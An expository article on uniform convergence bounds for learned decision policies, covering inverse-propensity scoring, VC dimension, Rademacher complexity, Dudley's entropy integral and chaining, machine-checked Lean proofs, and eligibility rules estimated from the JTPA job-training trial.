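# Uniform Convergence Bounds for Learned Policies: Chaining, Dudley's Entropy Integral and VC-Hull Classes

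## Choosing a decision rule from data, and the error to be bounded

Policy learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with choosing a decision rule from records of past decisions. A hospital may want a rule for referring patients to surgery, or an employment office a rule for filling places on a training course. The usual method is to estimate from the records how well each candidate rule would do, and to adopt the rule with the highest estimate. The winning rule's estimate tends to be too high, because a rule can have the highest estimate partly by luck. A uniform convergence bound limits the error by guaranteeing that, with high probability, every candidate rule's estimate is within a stated distance of its true performance. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the foundations in 1971, in work on how fast observed frequencies approach probabilities, and econometricians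 later applied the method to choosing treatments.

### Policies, value and regret

Take the employment office. For each applicant it knows a few facts x, say years of schooling and last year's earnings. A policy π is a rule that turns x into an action: π(x) = 1 means a training place, π(x) = 0 means none. Every applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(1), the earnings that would follow with a place, and Y(0), the earnings that would follow without one. The value of a policy is the average outcome if the office applied it to the whole population:

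V(π) = E[Y(π(X))].

If places cost money, the office can subtract the cost from Y(1) first. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017) study this problem in *Who should be treated?* and apply their method to a large American experiment, the National Job Training Partnership Act Study.

Law, budgets and the need to explain decisions restrict an office to a policy class Π, the set of policies from which it may choose. One common class consists of linear eligibility scores, which add up schooling and earnings with some weights and give a place to everyone whose total passes a threshold. The regret of a learned policy π̂ is the value of the best policy in the class, π*, minus the value of π̂. Athey and Wager (2018), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, measure value as the gain over treating no one, which leaves regret unchanged because the baseline cancels.

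Regret compares only the values of rules, so the learned rule can look nothing like π* and still have regret near zero if the two perform equally well. Low regret also does not make a rule good in absolute terms, since the best rule in a poor class is still poor. Finding a better rule then requires a richer class, which makes the estimates harder to trust.

### Scoring a policy on data that other decisions produced

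The records hold one outcome per applicant. For an applicant who got a place, that outcome is Y(1), and Y(0) is never observed. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, therefore treat policy evaluation as a missing-data problem, in which the relevant outcome is observed when the recorded action agrees with the policy and missing otherwise.

The problem is solvable under two assumptions. The first is unconfoundedness, which means that among applicants with the same x, the action does not depend on the potential outcomes. A lottery guarantees this, but it may fail if a caseworker picks people on a hunch. The second is overlap, which means that the propensity, the probability that the original process took a given action for a given x, must exceed some fixed κ > 0. The inverse-propensity score of a case is its outcome divided by the propensity of the action taken if that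 action agrees with the policy, and zero otherwise. The average of these scores, V̂(π), estimates V(π).

Suppose a lottery gave each applicant a place with probability 2/3, and the policy being tested gives places to people with fewer than 12 years of schooling. Earnings are in thousands of dollars.

| Schooling | Action under the policy | Action in the records | Propensity of that action | Earnings | Score |
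|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | place | place | 2/3 | 12 | 18 |
| 11 years | place | no place | 1/3 | 9 | 0 |
| 14 years | no place | no place | 1/3 | 15 | 45 |

The estimated value is (18 + 0 + 45)/3 = 21. The division corrects for the missing cases. The first applicant had a 2/3 chance of a score of 18 and a 1/3 chance of a score of 0, which averages to 12, the amount that applicant earns with a place. The estimate is therefore right on average over repeated lotteries, but with only three cases it is noisy, and here it is higher than what any of the three people earned.

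The same three rows can be used to score every other policy. Treating no one gets (0 + 27 + 45)/3 = 24 and treating everyone gets 18/3 = 6, so a learner choosing among the three policies would treat no one. The estimates also depend on how the outcome is coded. Adding 10 to all earnings raises the estimate by 15 for the earlier policy, 20 for treating no one and 5 for treating everyone, because the weights do not average to one in a small sample. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore suggest subtracting the sample mean from the outcomes before scoring.

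The scores are noisier when fewer cases receive non-zero weight. In a simulated example in *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, 2017), inverse-propensity weighting with the true propensities gave non-zero weight to fewer than 14 cases on average and had a root-mean-square error of 2.2. Weights chosen directly for balance used about 91 cases and had an error of 0.28. Doubly robust scores can also reduce the noise by starting from a predicted outcome and reweighting only the prediction errors.

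### Regret is at most twice the uniform deviation

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate in Π, and write err(π) = V̂(π) − V(π) for the amount by which the scores overrate a policy. Every value is then an estimate minus an error, and the regret of π̂ becomes

regret = [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + err(π̂) − err(π*).

The bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate of all and π* is one of the policies it beat. The other two terms are the estimation errors of single policies in Π. Neither can exceed in size the uniform deviation, the largest gap |V̂(π) − V(π)| over the class. Hence

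regret ≤ 2 · sup over π in Π of |V̂(π) − V(π)|.

The argument does not depend on training programmes or propensities. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, gives the same step for prediction in general, and adds that if the optimiser falls short of the true maximum by ε, the bound grows by ε. This matters in practice because finding the best linear rule exactly can be computationally hard.

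The policy π* does not depend on the sample, so with unbiased scores its error averages to zero, and only err(π̂) remains in expectation. This term measures how optimistic the selected policy's score is. An error bound for one fixed policy does not cover it, because π̂ depends on the data.

### How large the optimism can be

Suppose training has no effect on anyone. The outcome Y is +1 (in work a year later) or −1 (out of work), each with probability one half, and a fair lottery assigns the places. The office tests 1,000 policies on 1,000 cases and estimates each policy's gain over assigning places by coin toss. Each case contributes Y to that estimate if the policy and the lottery agree, and −Y if they disagree. Every policy's true gain is zero, and its estimated gain is the average of 1,000 fair ±1 flips, with a standard deviation of about 0.032.

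The expected maximum of N such averages over n cases is at most √(2 log N / n), with the natural logarithm. Let Z be one average and let λ > 0. For ±1 flips, E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(λ²/(2n)). The exponential of the maximum is at most the sum of the N exponentials, so exp(λ E[max]) ≤ N exp(λ²/(2n)). Taking logarithms gives E[max] ≤ (log N)/λ + λ/(2n), and choosing λ = √(2n log N) minimizes the right side and gives the bound.

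For N = n = 1,000 this is √(2 log(1000)/1000) ≈ 0.12. The office would believe it had found a rule that raises employment from 50 to 56 per cent, when in fact no rule has any effect. If the 1,000 policies are unrelated to one another, the true expected maximum is about 0.10, so the formula is close. The number of policies matters only through its logarithm, so ten policies give 0.07 and a million give 0.17. Reducing the optimism for 1,000 policies to 0.01 takes about 138,000 cases.

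### The union bound, and where it stops

For a finite class, the same reasoning gives a guarantee with a stated confidence. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single fixed policy whose scores lie in an interval of width B: the chance that its estimate misses its value by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2nt²/B²). The chance that at least one of N policies misses by more than t is at most the sum of the N separate chances. That is the union bound, and it needs no independence between policies. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving, with probability at least 1 − δ every policy in the class satisfies

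|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ B √(log(2N/δ) / 2n).

In the example B = 2, so at 95 per cent confidence all 1,000 estimated gains lie within 0.146 of their true values, and regret is at most 0.29. With real propensities, B grows as overlap shrinks. If outcomes lie in a range of width M centred on zero and propensities are at least κ, then B = M/κ.

If a class is infinite, N is infinite and this formula gives an infinite bound. Almost every class of practical interest is infinite. Even "a place for everyone who earned less than c" contains infinitely many policies, one for each c. But on a sample of 1,000 applicants with different earnings, moving c between two neighbouring earnings figures changes nobody's treatment, so these policies produce only 1,001 different allocations of places.

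### Counting labellings: the VC dimension

A class of yes-or-no rules shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Empirical-process texts often use the VC index instead, which is one larger.

The rules "earned less than c" shatter any single applicant, since a high c gives that person a place and a low c does not. With two applicants, no c gives a place to the higher earner alone, so the VC dimension is 1. Linear rules in two variables have VC dimension 3. If three applicants do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate any subset of them from the others. No four applicants can be shattered, because either one lies inside the triangle formed by the others and no line cuts it off alone, or the four form a quadrilateral and no line separates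 one diagonal pair from the other. In general, linear eligibility rules in d variables with a free threshold have VC dimension d + 1.

The VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but not always. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give the example of the rules that round 0.5·sin(θx) up to 0 or 1, which have a single parameter θ and infinite VC dimension. They also show why a class with infinite VC dimension cannot be learned when the labels are yes or no. If a class shatters some set of 2m points, then for every learning algorithm there is a population on which one rule in the class makes no mistakes, but the algorithm, trained on m cases, has at least a 1 in 7 chance of getting an eighth or more of the population wrong.

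A finite dimension, on the other hand, keeps the number of labellings small. The Sauer-Shelah lemma puts the number of ways in which a class of VC dimension d can label m points at no more than

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d),

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to pick i points out of m. For m > d + 1 this sum is at most (em/d)^d. Growth is polynomial in m, where the number of conceivable labellings is 2^m. The proof in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David establishes something stronger, that a class never produces more labellings of a sample than there are subsets of the sample that it shatters. They remove one point and apply induction twice, to the labellings of the remaining points and to those among them that the class can extend both ways on the removed point.

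For 1,000 applicants, the half-line rules produce 1,001 labellings, which is exactly the lemma's limit. For linear rules in two variables the limit is about 167 million, compared with 2^1000 possible labellings, a number with 302 digits. The lemma is loose here, because straight lines split 1,000 points in general position in only 999,002 ways. This looseness matters little once we take the logarithm of the count.

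### Symmetrisation and Rademacher complexity

The number of labellings on the sample cannot yet replace N in the union bound, because it limits the number of distinct estimates V̂(π) but not the number of distinct values V(π). Two policies that treat every sampled applicant alike have the same estimate, but they may treat the rest of the population differently and so have different values. Symmetrisation solves this by removing the population from the problem.

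Imagine a second, independent sample of n cases, which nobody has to collect. The value V(π) is the expected estimate on that second sample, V̂′(π). The largest gap between V̂(π) and an average of V̂′(π) is at most the average of the largest gap, so the expected uniform deviation is at most the expected largest difference between the two samples' estimates. Now pair the cases, first with first, second with second, and so on. Both members of a pair come from the same distribution, and swapping them changes nothing in expectation, though it flips the sign of that pair's contribution. One can therefore multiply each pair's difference by an independent random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the expectation stays the same. Splitting the difference back into its two samples gives two identical terms. Writing f_π(Zᵢ) for the score of case i under π, each term is

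R_n(Π) = E[ sup over π in Π of |(1/n) Σ σᵢ f_π(Zᵢ)| ],

the Rademacher complexity of the class. The expected uniform deviation is at most 2R_n(Π).

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best policy in a class can match coin flips that replace the real outcomes. A class that can fit pure noise closely will also fit the noise in real scores. Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity applies to scores of any size and adapts to the observed sample.

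Moving from an average to a guarantee takes one more step. If all scores lie between −b and b, replacing one case changes the uniform deviation by at most 2b/n, and McDiarmid's inequality, a tail bound for functions with that property, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

sup |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ 2R_n(Π) + b √(2 log(1/δ) / n).

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, have checked this whole chain in the proof assistant Lean 4, including the conditions under which a supremum over uncountably many policies is a random variable. With b = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the term added by McDiarmid's inequality is 0.08. The simpler route in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which bounds the expected deviation and then divides by δ, gives a much looser bound. For classifiers of VC dimension 3 and 1,000 cases, their expected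 deviation is at most 0.19. Dividing by 0.05 gives 3.8, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1, while McDiarmid's inequality gives 0.27.

Because the sample is fixed and only the signs are random, we can count labellings. If the class produces S labellings, the exponential argument used for the 1,000 worthless policies gives R_n(Π) ≤ b √(2 log(2S)/n), where the 2 inside the logarithm comes from the absolute value. For scores of ±1 and linear rules in two variables, the Sauer-Shelah count gives a bound of 0.20. The expected uniform deviation is then at most 0.40, which is a weak guarantee for a gain that can never exceed 1.

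Part of the weakness comes from counting labellings. For the half-line rules, again coded 1 for a place and 0 for none, the count of 1,001 labellings gives a Rademacher complexity of at most 0.12. The true value is about a third of that. If the applicants are ordered by earnings, the sum for threshold c is a running total of coin flips, whose largest absolute value over 1,000 flips averages about 40, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.04. The union bound treats each threshold as a separate chance of error, although neighbouring thresholds differ in the treatment of only one applicant and so have almost the same error. For an estimator with unknown propensities, *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) gives a uniform deviation of order √(VC(Π)/m) on m cases, without the logarithm of the sample size that counting labellings introduces. Removing that logarithm requires a measure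 of how close policies are to one another, which covering numbers provide.

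## How chaining turns a bound for one policy into a bound for all

Similar policies have similar errors, so a bound on one policy's error nearly bounds its neighbours' errors too. Chaining applies this idea at many scales. It requires a distance between policies and a bound on how much the errors of two policies at a given distance can differ.

### Distances, covers and packings

On a sample of n cases, the empirical L2 distance between two policies is

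d(π, π′) = √( (1/n) Σ (f_π(Zᵢ) − f_π′(Zᵢ))² ),

where f_π(Zᵢ) is again the score of case i under π. Suppose a score is 1 for a place and 0 for none. Each squared difference is then 1 if the policies disagree about that applicant and 0 if they agree, so the distance is the square root of the share of applicants on whom they disagree. Rules that disagree on a quarter of the sample are 0.5 apart, and rules that disagree on one per cent are 0.1 apart.

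An ε-cover is a set of policies such that every policy in the class lies within ε of a member of the set. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. The concept goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov's work in the 1930s and 1950s, according to *Maximal Inequalities and Some Applications* (2022). The packing number D(ε) is the largest number of policies in the class that all lie at least ε apart.

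Covering and packing numbers are equivalent up to a factor of two in the radius. Kakade proves in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers* that D(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ D(ε). A ball of radius ε cannot contain two policies that are 2ε apart, so a cover needs at least one ball for each member of a 2ε-packing. A largest ε-packing is also an ε-cover, because any policy it left uncovered could be added to it.

For threshold rules both numbers are easy to find. With the applicants ordered by earnings, moving the threshold past k of them changes k treatments, so the new rule lies √(k/n) from the old one. One threshold therefore covers all those within nε² places on either side of it, and about 1/(2ε²) evenly spaced thresholds cover the class. A simpler and safe upper estimate is ε⁻². At ε = 0.1, every rule in the class agrees with one of fifty thresholds on all but at most one per cent of the sample, whether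 the sample holds ten thousand applicants or ten million.

A single cover already gives a bound. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the signed averages (1/n) Σ σᵢ f_π(Zᵢ) of two policies differ by at most the distance between them. Replacing every policy by the nearest member of an ε-cover therefore changes the result by at most ε. The exponential argument of the previous section then deals with the N(ε) members:

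Rademacher complexity ≤ ε + √(2 log N(ε) / n).

The first term is loose because Cauchy-Schwarz allows for signs that line up perfectly with the difference between two policies, which random signs almost never do. Reducing ε to about 1/√n requires a cover so fine that log N(ε) is again about log n. Chaining instead keeps the coarse cover, approximates the remainder with a finer cover, and then approximates what is left with one finer still.

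This argument bounds signed sums, so from here on R_n⁺ stands for the Rademacher complexity without the absolute value. Sonoda and colleagues formalize both versions and prove lemmas connecting them. The one-sided version is enough for regret because, in expectation, only the amount by which the scores overrate the chosen policy matters, and that amount is at most 2R_n⁺. If the class contains a policy whose scores are all zero, the version with the absolute value is at most twice the one-sided version.

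### Orlicz norms and the largest of many variables

Chaining applies the union bound many times to variables of very different sizes. An Orlicz norm measures the size of a random variable by how fast its tails fall. Rinaldo and Green (2016), in *Lecture 20*, define a family of such norms from the functions exp(x^q) − 1, with q between 1 and 2. The case q = 2 gives the sub-Gaussian norm:

‖Z‖ = the smallest C > 0 with E[exp(Z²/C²) − 1] ≤ 1.

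A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s has norm √(8/3)·s, about 1.63s. A variable whose tail falls only as fast as exp(−t) has an infinite norm, since exp(Z²/C²) then has no finite mean for any C. Markov's inequality turns the norm into a tail bound. The mean of exp(Z²/‖Z‖²) is at most 2, so

P(|Z| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/‖Z‖²).

Let Z be the difference between the signed averages of two policies at distance d. The inequality for coin flips from the previous section gives E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(λ²d²/(2n)) for every λ. Set λ = √2·g/C, where g is a standard normal variable independent of everything else, and average over g. The left side becomes E[exp(Z²/C²)] and the right side becomes (1 − 2d²/(nC²))^(−1/2), which equals 2 when C = √(8/3)·d/√n. The norm of Z is therefore at most √(8/3)·d/√n ≈ 1.63·d/√n, so halving the distance between two policies halves this bound.

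The maximal inequality extends this to many variables. Suppose Z₁, …, Z_m all have norm at most C. The largest of the m variables exp(Zᵢ²/C²) is at most their sum, so its mean is at most 2m. Raise this largest variable to the power 1/K², with K² = 1 + log₂ m. Jensen's inequality says that the mean of such a power is at most the same power of the mean, which is (2m)^(1/K²) = 2. By the definition of the norm,

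‖max |Zᵢ|‖ ≤ √(1 + log₂ m) · C.

The factor is 3.3 for a thousand variables and 4.6 for a million, and the variables may depend on one another in any way.

For expectations, the direct argument gives a slightly better constant than the argument through the norm. Massart's lemma is the direct argument applied to signed averages. If m vectors of scores all have empirical L2 length at most r, the largest of their signed averages has mean at most r√(2 log m / n). The proof of Dudley's bound uses this lemma.

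### The proof of Dudley's bound

Richard Dudley's *The sizes of compact subsets of Hilbert space and continuity of Gaussian processes* (1967) uses covering numbers to study when a Gaussian process (a family of jointly normal variables) has continuous paths. Guédon and Prochno (2024), in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, note that Dudley carried out all the essential steps for the inequality that now bears his name but did not state it. The proof below follows Kakade.

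For a fixed sample, suppose that every policy in the class lies within distance 1 of a single policy π₀. With scores of 1 and 0, π₀ can be the policy that treats no one.

Let T₀ contain only π₀. For j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let T_j be a smallest cover of the policy class with radius α_j = 2^(−j). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kolmogorov's chaining method. Dudley's entropy integral* uses nested sets, adding policies to the previous set until every policy in the class is within the current radius of a chosen one. Nesting is tidier, but the proof does not need it.

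**Telescoping.** Let c_j(π) be the member of T_j nearest to π. For any depth J,

f_π = f_π₀ + Σ (f_{c_j(π)} − f_{c_{j−1}(π)}) + (f_π − f_{c_J(π)}),

with j running from 1 to J. All the intermediate terms cancel. The chain leads from π₀ through better and better approximations to π, and each bracket in the sum is one link. The signed average of f_π₀ has mean zero, because π₀ does not depend on the signs. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so each level can have its own bound.

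**Links.** By the triangle inequality, a link at level j has length at most α_j + α_{j−1} = 3α_j. Every link joins a member of T_{j−1} to a member of T_j, so there are at most N(α_j)² different links at that level, however many policies the class contains. Massart's lemma bounds the expected largest signed average among them by

3α_j √(2 log N(α_j)² / n) = 6α_j √(log N(α_j) / n).

**Remainder.** The last bracket has length at most α_J, and Cauchy-Schwarz bounds its signed average by α_J.

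**Integral.** Because the radii halve, α_j = 2(α_j − α_{j+1}). Covering numbers can only grow as the radius shrinks, so √(log N(ε)) is at least √(log N(α_j)) everywhere between α_{j+1} and α_j. The level-j bound is therefore at most 12/√n times the integral of √(log N(ε)) over that interval. The intervals fit together without overlap. Letting J grow makes the remainder vanish and leaves Dudley's entropy integral:

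R_n⁺ ≤ (12/√n) ∫₀¹ √(log N(ε)) dε.

If the class has radius b around π₀, the upper limit is b.

Guédon and Prochno explain why union bounds work along the chain when a single union bound at the outset does not. Links at finer levels are more numerous but shorter, and the square root of the logarithm of their number grows far more slowly than their lengths shrink. If N(ε) is a power of 1/ε, level j contributes roughly 2^(−j)√j, and the sum over all levels is a constant. The sample size then enters the bound only through the factor 1/√n.

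Chaining can improve a bound by more than a logarithmic factor. One example is the class of policies that give each applicant a probability of a place that never falls as need rises. Rounding the probabilities down to multiples of ε shows that log N(ε) is at most about (log n)/ε. The best single cover then gives a bound of order (log n / n)^(1/3), as Kakade works out for increasing functions in general. Chaining gives order √(log n / n), because the integral of 1/√ε down to zero is finite. Ignoring logarithms, the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows as the cube of 1/accuracy with the single-cover bound, but only as the square with chaining. Because of the constants, the chaining bound with the 12 becomes smaller than the single-cover bound for this class only beyond about 17 million cases.

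### Stopping the chain early

Some classes are so rich that √(log N(ε)) has no finite integral near zero. This happens if a covering bound that holds for every sample size grows like log N(ε) = ε⁻² or faster. The proof needs little change, because the chain can stop at any depth and leave the rest to Cauchy-Schwarz. The result is the truncated form:

R_n⁺ ≤ the smallest value, over α ≥ 0, of 4α + (12/√n) ∫_α^b √(log N(ε)) dε.

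Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero shows that the chain should stop at the radius where the metric entropy equals n/9. Below that radius, another link would add more to the bound than it removes from the remainder. For 10,000 cases, the chain stops at an entropy of 1,111. Threshold rules can label 10,000 cases in only 10,001 ways, so their entropy never exceeds 9.2 and α = 0 is the best choice.

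### Threshold policies for 10,000 applicants

The class "a place for everyone who earned less than c" is simple enough to compare the bound with the truth. Take n = 10,000 applicants with different earnings, and scores of 1 and 0. With N(ε) = ε⁻², the integrand is √(2 log(1/ε)). Substituting ε = exp(−u²/2) turns the integrand into u and gives

∫₀¹ √(2 log(1/ε)) dε = ∫₀^∞ u² exp(−u²/2) du = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25.

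Dudley's bound is then 12 × 1.25/√n, or about 15/√n. For 10,000 applicants this is 0.15.

The true complexity is about 0.008. The signed sum for a threshold is again a running total of coin flips, and the largest value of that total over n flips averages about √(2n/π). For n = 10,000 this is about 80, and dividing by n gives 0.008. The figure of 40 for 1,000 flips in the previous section was the largest absolute value, which is bigger on average because it also counts totals below zero.

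The union bound over 10,001 labellings gives √(2 log(10,001)/10,000) = 0.043. This is more than five times the true value, and Dudley's bound is more than three times the union bound. Chaining removes the factor √(log n) but introduces a constant of about 15. Dudley's bound is therefore smaller than the union bound only if √(2 log n) exceeds 15.04, which requires log n > 36π ≈ 113, or more than about 10⁴⁹ applicants.

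We can trace the 15 to the individual links. For this class, we know the exact sizes of the smallest covers, and the chain ends after seven levels, when the cover contains every labelling and leaves no remainder.

| Radius | Applicants on whom a rule and its nearest cover member may disagree | Thresholds in the smallest cover | Level's share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2,500 | 2 | 0.025 |
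| 1/4 | 625 | 8 | 0.022 |
| 1/8 | 156 | 32 | 0.014 |
| 1/16 | 39 | 127 | 0.008 |
| 1/32 | 9 | 527 | 0.005 |
| 1/64 | 2 | 2,001 | 0.003 |
| 1/128 | 0 | 10,001 | 0.001 |

The levels add up to 0.078, so nearly half of the 0.15 comes from replacing the sum with an integral and the exact cover sizes with ε⁻². The three coarsest covers, with at most 32 thresholds each, account for almost four fifths of the sum. Distinguishing all 10,001 labellings adds only 0.001, whereas the plain union bound applies the factor √(log 10,001) to policies of full size.

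The general proof loses more in two places. It counts every pair of members from neighbouring covers as a possible link, and it allows each link a length of 3α_j. Thresholds allow a tighter chain. If we cut the ordered sample into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, the running total up to any applicant is a sum of block totals with at most one block from each level, just as a whole number is a sum of distinct powers of two. At level j only 2^(j−1) blocks can occur, each made of n/2^j coin flips. Applying Massart's lemma to these blocks and adding up the levels gives about 4.4/√n, which is 0.044 for 10,000 applicants and almost the same as the union bound. As the sample grows, this bound levels off near 4.5/√n, while the union bound keeps growing relative to 1/√n and is larger beyond about 25,000 applicants. The figure of 10⁴⁹ is therefore due to the constant 12, and a chain built for a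 specific class can be useful at ordinary sample sizes.

The bound from the economical chain is still more than five times the true value, because it adds the worst block of each level as if one threshold could collect all of them, and because Massart's lemma is loose when a level has only one or two blocks.

Covering numbers also give a lower bound, at least if normal variables replace the coin flips. By Sudakov's inequality, the expected supremum is at least a constant times ε√(log N(ε)) for every ε. Guédon and Prochno describe both bounds as areas under the curve √(log N(ε)). Dudley's upper bound uses the whole area, and Sudakov's lower bound uses the largest rectangle that fits beneath the curve. For threshold rules the whole area is 1.25 and the largest rectangle is 0.61, so the covering numbers determine the order, 1/√n, and leave only the constant unknown. In other classes, such as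 ellipsoids in a Hilbert space, Dudley's bound can be too large by more than a constant factor. Michel Talagrand's generic chaining closes this gap.

### Pollard's exponential version

Dudley's bound controls an expectation, so the previous section added McDiarmid's inequality to get a high-probability guarantee. David Pollard's 1990 lectures on empirical processes contain a version of chaining that gives such a guarantee directly by bounding the Orlicz norm of the supremum. *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) restates Pollard's lemmas and adds a truncated form.

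The norm now uses the function Ψ(x) = exp(x²)/5. A variable of norm C satisfies P(|Z| > t) ≤ 5 exp(−t²/C²), and the norm of the largest of m variables is at most √(2 + log m) times the largest individual norm. The proof again sums links whose lengths halve, this time with packings. Since a norm obeys the triangle inequality, the levels add up just as expectations do. If the class contains a policy with zero scores, the norm of sup |(1/n) Σ σᵢ f_π(Zᵢ)| is at most

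3α + (9/√n) ∫_α^b √(log D(ε/2)) dε

for every α ≥ 0. Here D(ε/2) is the packing number at half the radius. Suppose a number J bounds this expression for every sample. Symmetrisation works for any increasing convex function, so the norm of the uniform deviation is at most 2J, and the tail bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

sup |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ 2J √(log(5/δ)).

For the threshold rules, D(ε/2) is about 4/ε², the integral is 1.78 and J is 0.16, so at 95 per cent confidence all estimates lie within 0.69 of their true values. Combining Dudley's integral with McDiarmid's inequality gives 0.40. This bound is smaller because McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.024 for confidence, while Pollard's version multiplies the complexity term by √(log 100) ≈ 2.1. The union bound over labellings, with McDiarmid's inequality, gives 0.11.

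Pollard's version is more useful if scores have no fixed upper limit, since it does not depend on how far a single case can move the deviation. It also combines well with a contraction lemma for scores passed through a function that maps zero to zero and has slope at most L. The lemma bounds the new supremum in terms of the old one, with a factor of 2L inside Ψ and a factor of 3/2 outside. Chang and colleagues use this to reduce differences of squared errors to linear functions, whose packing numbers are easy to bound. The result must hold for all possible regression targets at once, because their method for evaluating a policy over many time steps fits a new regression each round to targets that depend on the previous fit.

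Lowering the upper limit of the integral can also tighten the bound. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Consequences of the generalized VC inequality* considers functions f with values between 0 and 1 and gives a guarantee whose integral stops at √(2E[f]), so the integral is smaller when f has a small mean. For a threshold rule that treats half the population the integral is 1.78, and for one that treats one per cent it is 0.38. Localisation applies the same principle to policies close to the best one. The constants in the MIT guarantee again make it too loose to be useful here. With 10,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence, the rule that treats one per cent gets an error bound of 0.11 on a mean of only 0.01.

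### Machine-checked proofs

The proof above passes from finite covers to an infinite class in a single phrase, "letting J grow". A proof assistant does not accept that step without a justification. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalised Dudley's theorem in Lean 4 for every sub-Gaussian process, that is, every family of variables X_t in which E[exp(λ(X_s − X_t))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²d(s,t)²/2). Their version states that

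E[sup X_t] ≤ 12√2 · σ ∫₀^D √(log N(ε)) dε,

where D is the diameter of the index set. For coin flips σ is 1/√n, so the constant is about 17 instead of 12, and the threshold bound becomes 0.21.

The formal statement lists conditions that textbooks often leave out. The index set must have a finite cover at every radius, the exponentials of the increments must have finite means, the paths must be continuous, and the entropy integral must be finite. Signed averages of bounded scores satisfy all of these on any fixed sample. The paths are continuous because, by Cauchy-Schwarz, policies that are close together have signed averages that are close together. The policies' scores on n cases form a bounded set in n dimensions, so the covers and the entropy integral are finite. The integral can still grow with n, so a useful bound needs covering numbers that do not grow with n.

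The formal proof first uses Fatou's lemma to extend the bound from finite covers to a countable dense set. The lemma applies only to non-negative quantities, and the supremum can be negative, so the proof adds a shift that cancels in expectation. Because the paths are continuous, the bound then holds on the full set.

The project comprises about 30,000 lines of Lean and took some 500 hours of supervised work. People planned the proofs, and an AI agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.5, wrote most of the formal steps. Zhang and colleagues found three false intermediate goals that had passed several rounds of checking by the AI. One of them required a bound on the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε), which can be arbitrarily large even when the covering number is finite at every radius. The agent could not prove it and kept proposing larger restructurings until a person found a counterexample.

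Sonoda and colleagues separately formalised an entropy-integral bound for the empirical Rademacher complexity, the special case that policy learning uses. Combining it with their symmetrisation and McDiarmid theorems gives a machine-checked proof that uses covering numbers to derive a high-probability guarantee for every policy in a class.

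## Eligibility rules learned from a randomised trial

Threshold rules use one fact about each applicant. Most real eligibility rules combine several, which makes the class of possible rules larger and harder to cover. Kitagawa and Tetenov used data from a training programme to choose a rule from such a class. They also proved how regret depends on the VC dimension of the class, the range of the outcome and the overlap.

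### The job-training trial

In 1986 the US Department of Labor commissioned the National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study, a randomised experiment to measure the benefits and costs of training programmes. Applicants entered between 1987 and 1989, according to *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning* (2024). A lottery made two thirds of them eligible for training, job-search assistance and other services for 18 months. The outcome is total earnings over the 30 months after the lottery. Some eligible people never used the services, but Kitagawa and Tetenov compare people by eligibility because an office decides only who may take part.

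Kitagawa and Tetenov's 2018 *Econometrica* article uses 9,223 adults with data on education and prior earnings. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) splits this sample into 6,133 eligible people and 3,090 others, and average earnings differ by $1,176 between the two groups. The gains in the table below come from the 2017 working paper, which uses 11,204 adults.

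The rules depend on years of education and on earnings in the year before the lottery. Kitagawa and Tetenov leave out race, gender and age, which officials usually may not use. They consider quadrant rules and linear rules. A quadrant rule sets a cutoff for each variable and treats people who are on the chosen side of both. A linear rule treats people whose eligibility score, a linear function of education and earnings, passes a cutoff, so this class has VC dimension 3.

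The table gives the estimated gain per person in the population over treating no one, with 95 per cent intervals. The last two columns subtract $774, the average cost of making one person eligible.

| Rule | Share treated, no cost | Gain, no cost | Share treated, with cost | Gain, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | $1,157 ($513 to $1,801) | 100% | $385 (−$259 to $1,028) |
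| Best quadrant rule | 93% | $1,277 ($519 to $2,034) | 83% | $687 (−$71 to $1,445) |
| Best linear rule | 90% | $1,408 ($592 to $2,225) | 90% | $712 (−$107 to $1,532) |
| Linear regression | 100% | $1,157 | 96% | $466 |
| Kernel regression | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

The regression rules predict earnings with and without eligibility, then treat everyone whose predicted earnings are higher with it. Kernel regression, which fits a flexible surface instead of a plane, has the highest estimated gain, but it produces a patchy map of eligible people that an office would struggle to explain. Linear regression gives prior earnings a positive weight, while the best linear rule gives them a negative one. If the true effects are not linear, the linear regression rule can stay worse than the best linear rule however large the sample.

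Except for linear regression, the estimated gains rise as the policy class becomes more flexible. Better targeting would produce this pattern, but so would optimistic bias, which according to Kitagawa and Tetenov grows with the complexity of the class. "Treat everyone" is a single rule fixed in advance, so its estimate has no such bias. *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (2024) therefore uses the gain from treating everyone as a robust lower bound on what the best rule can achieve. It also estimates a gain of $1,440 for a single-cutoff rule that treats everyone with at most 15 years of education.

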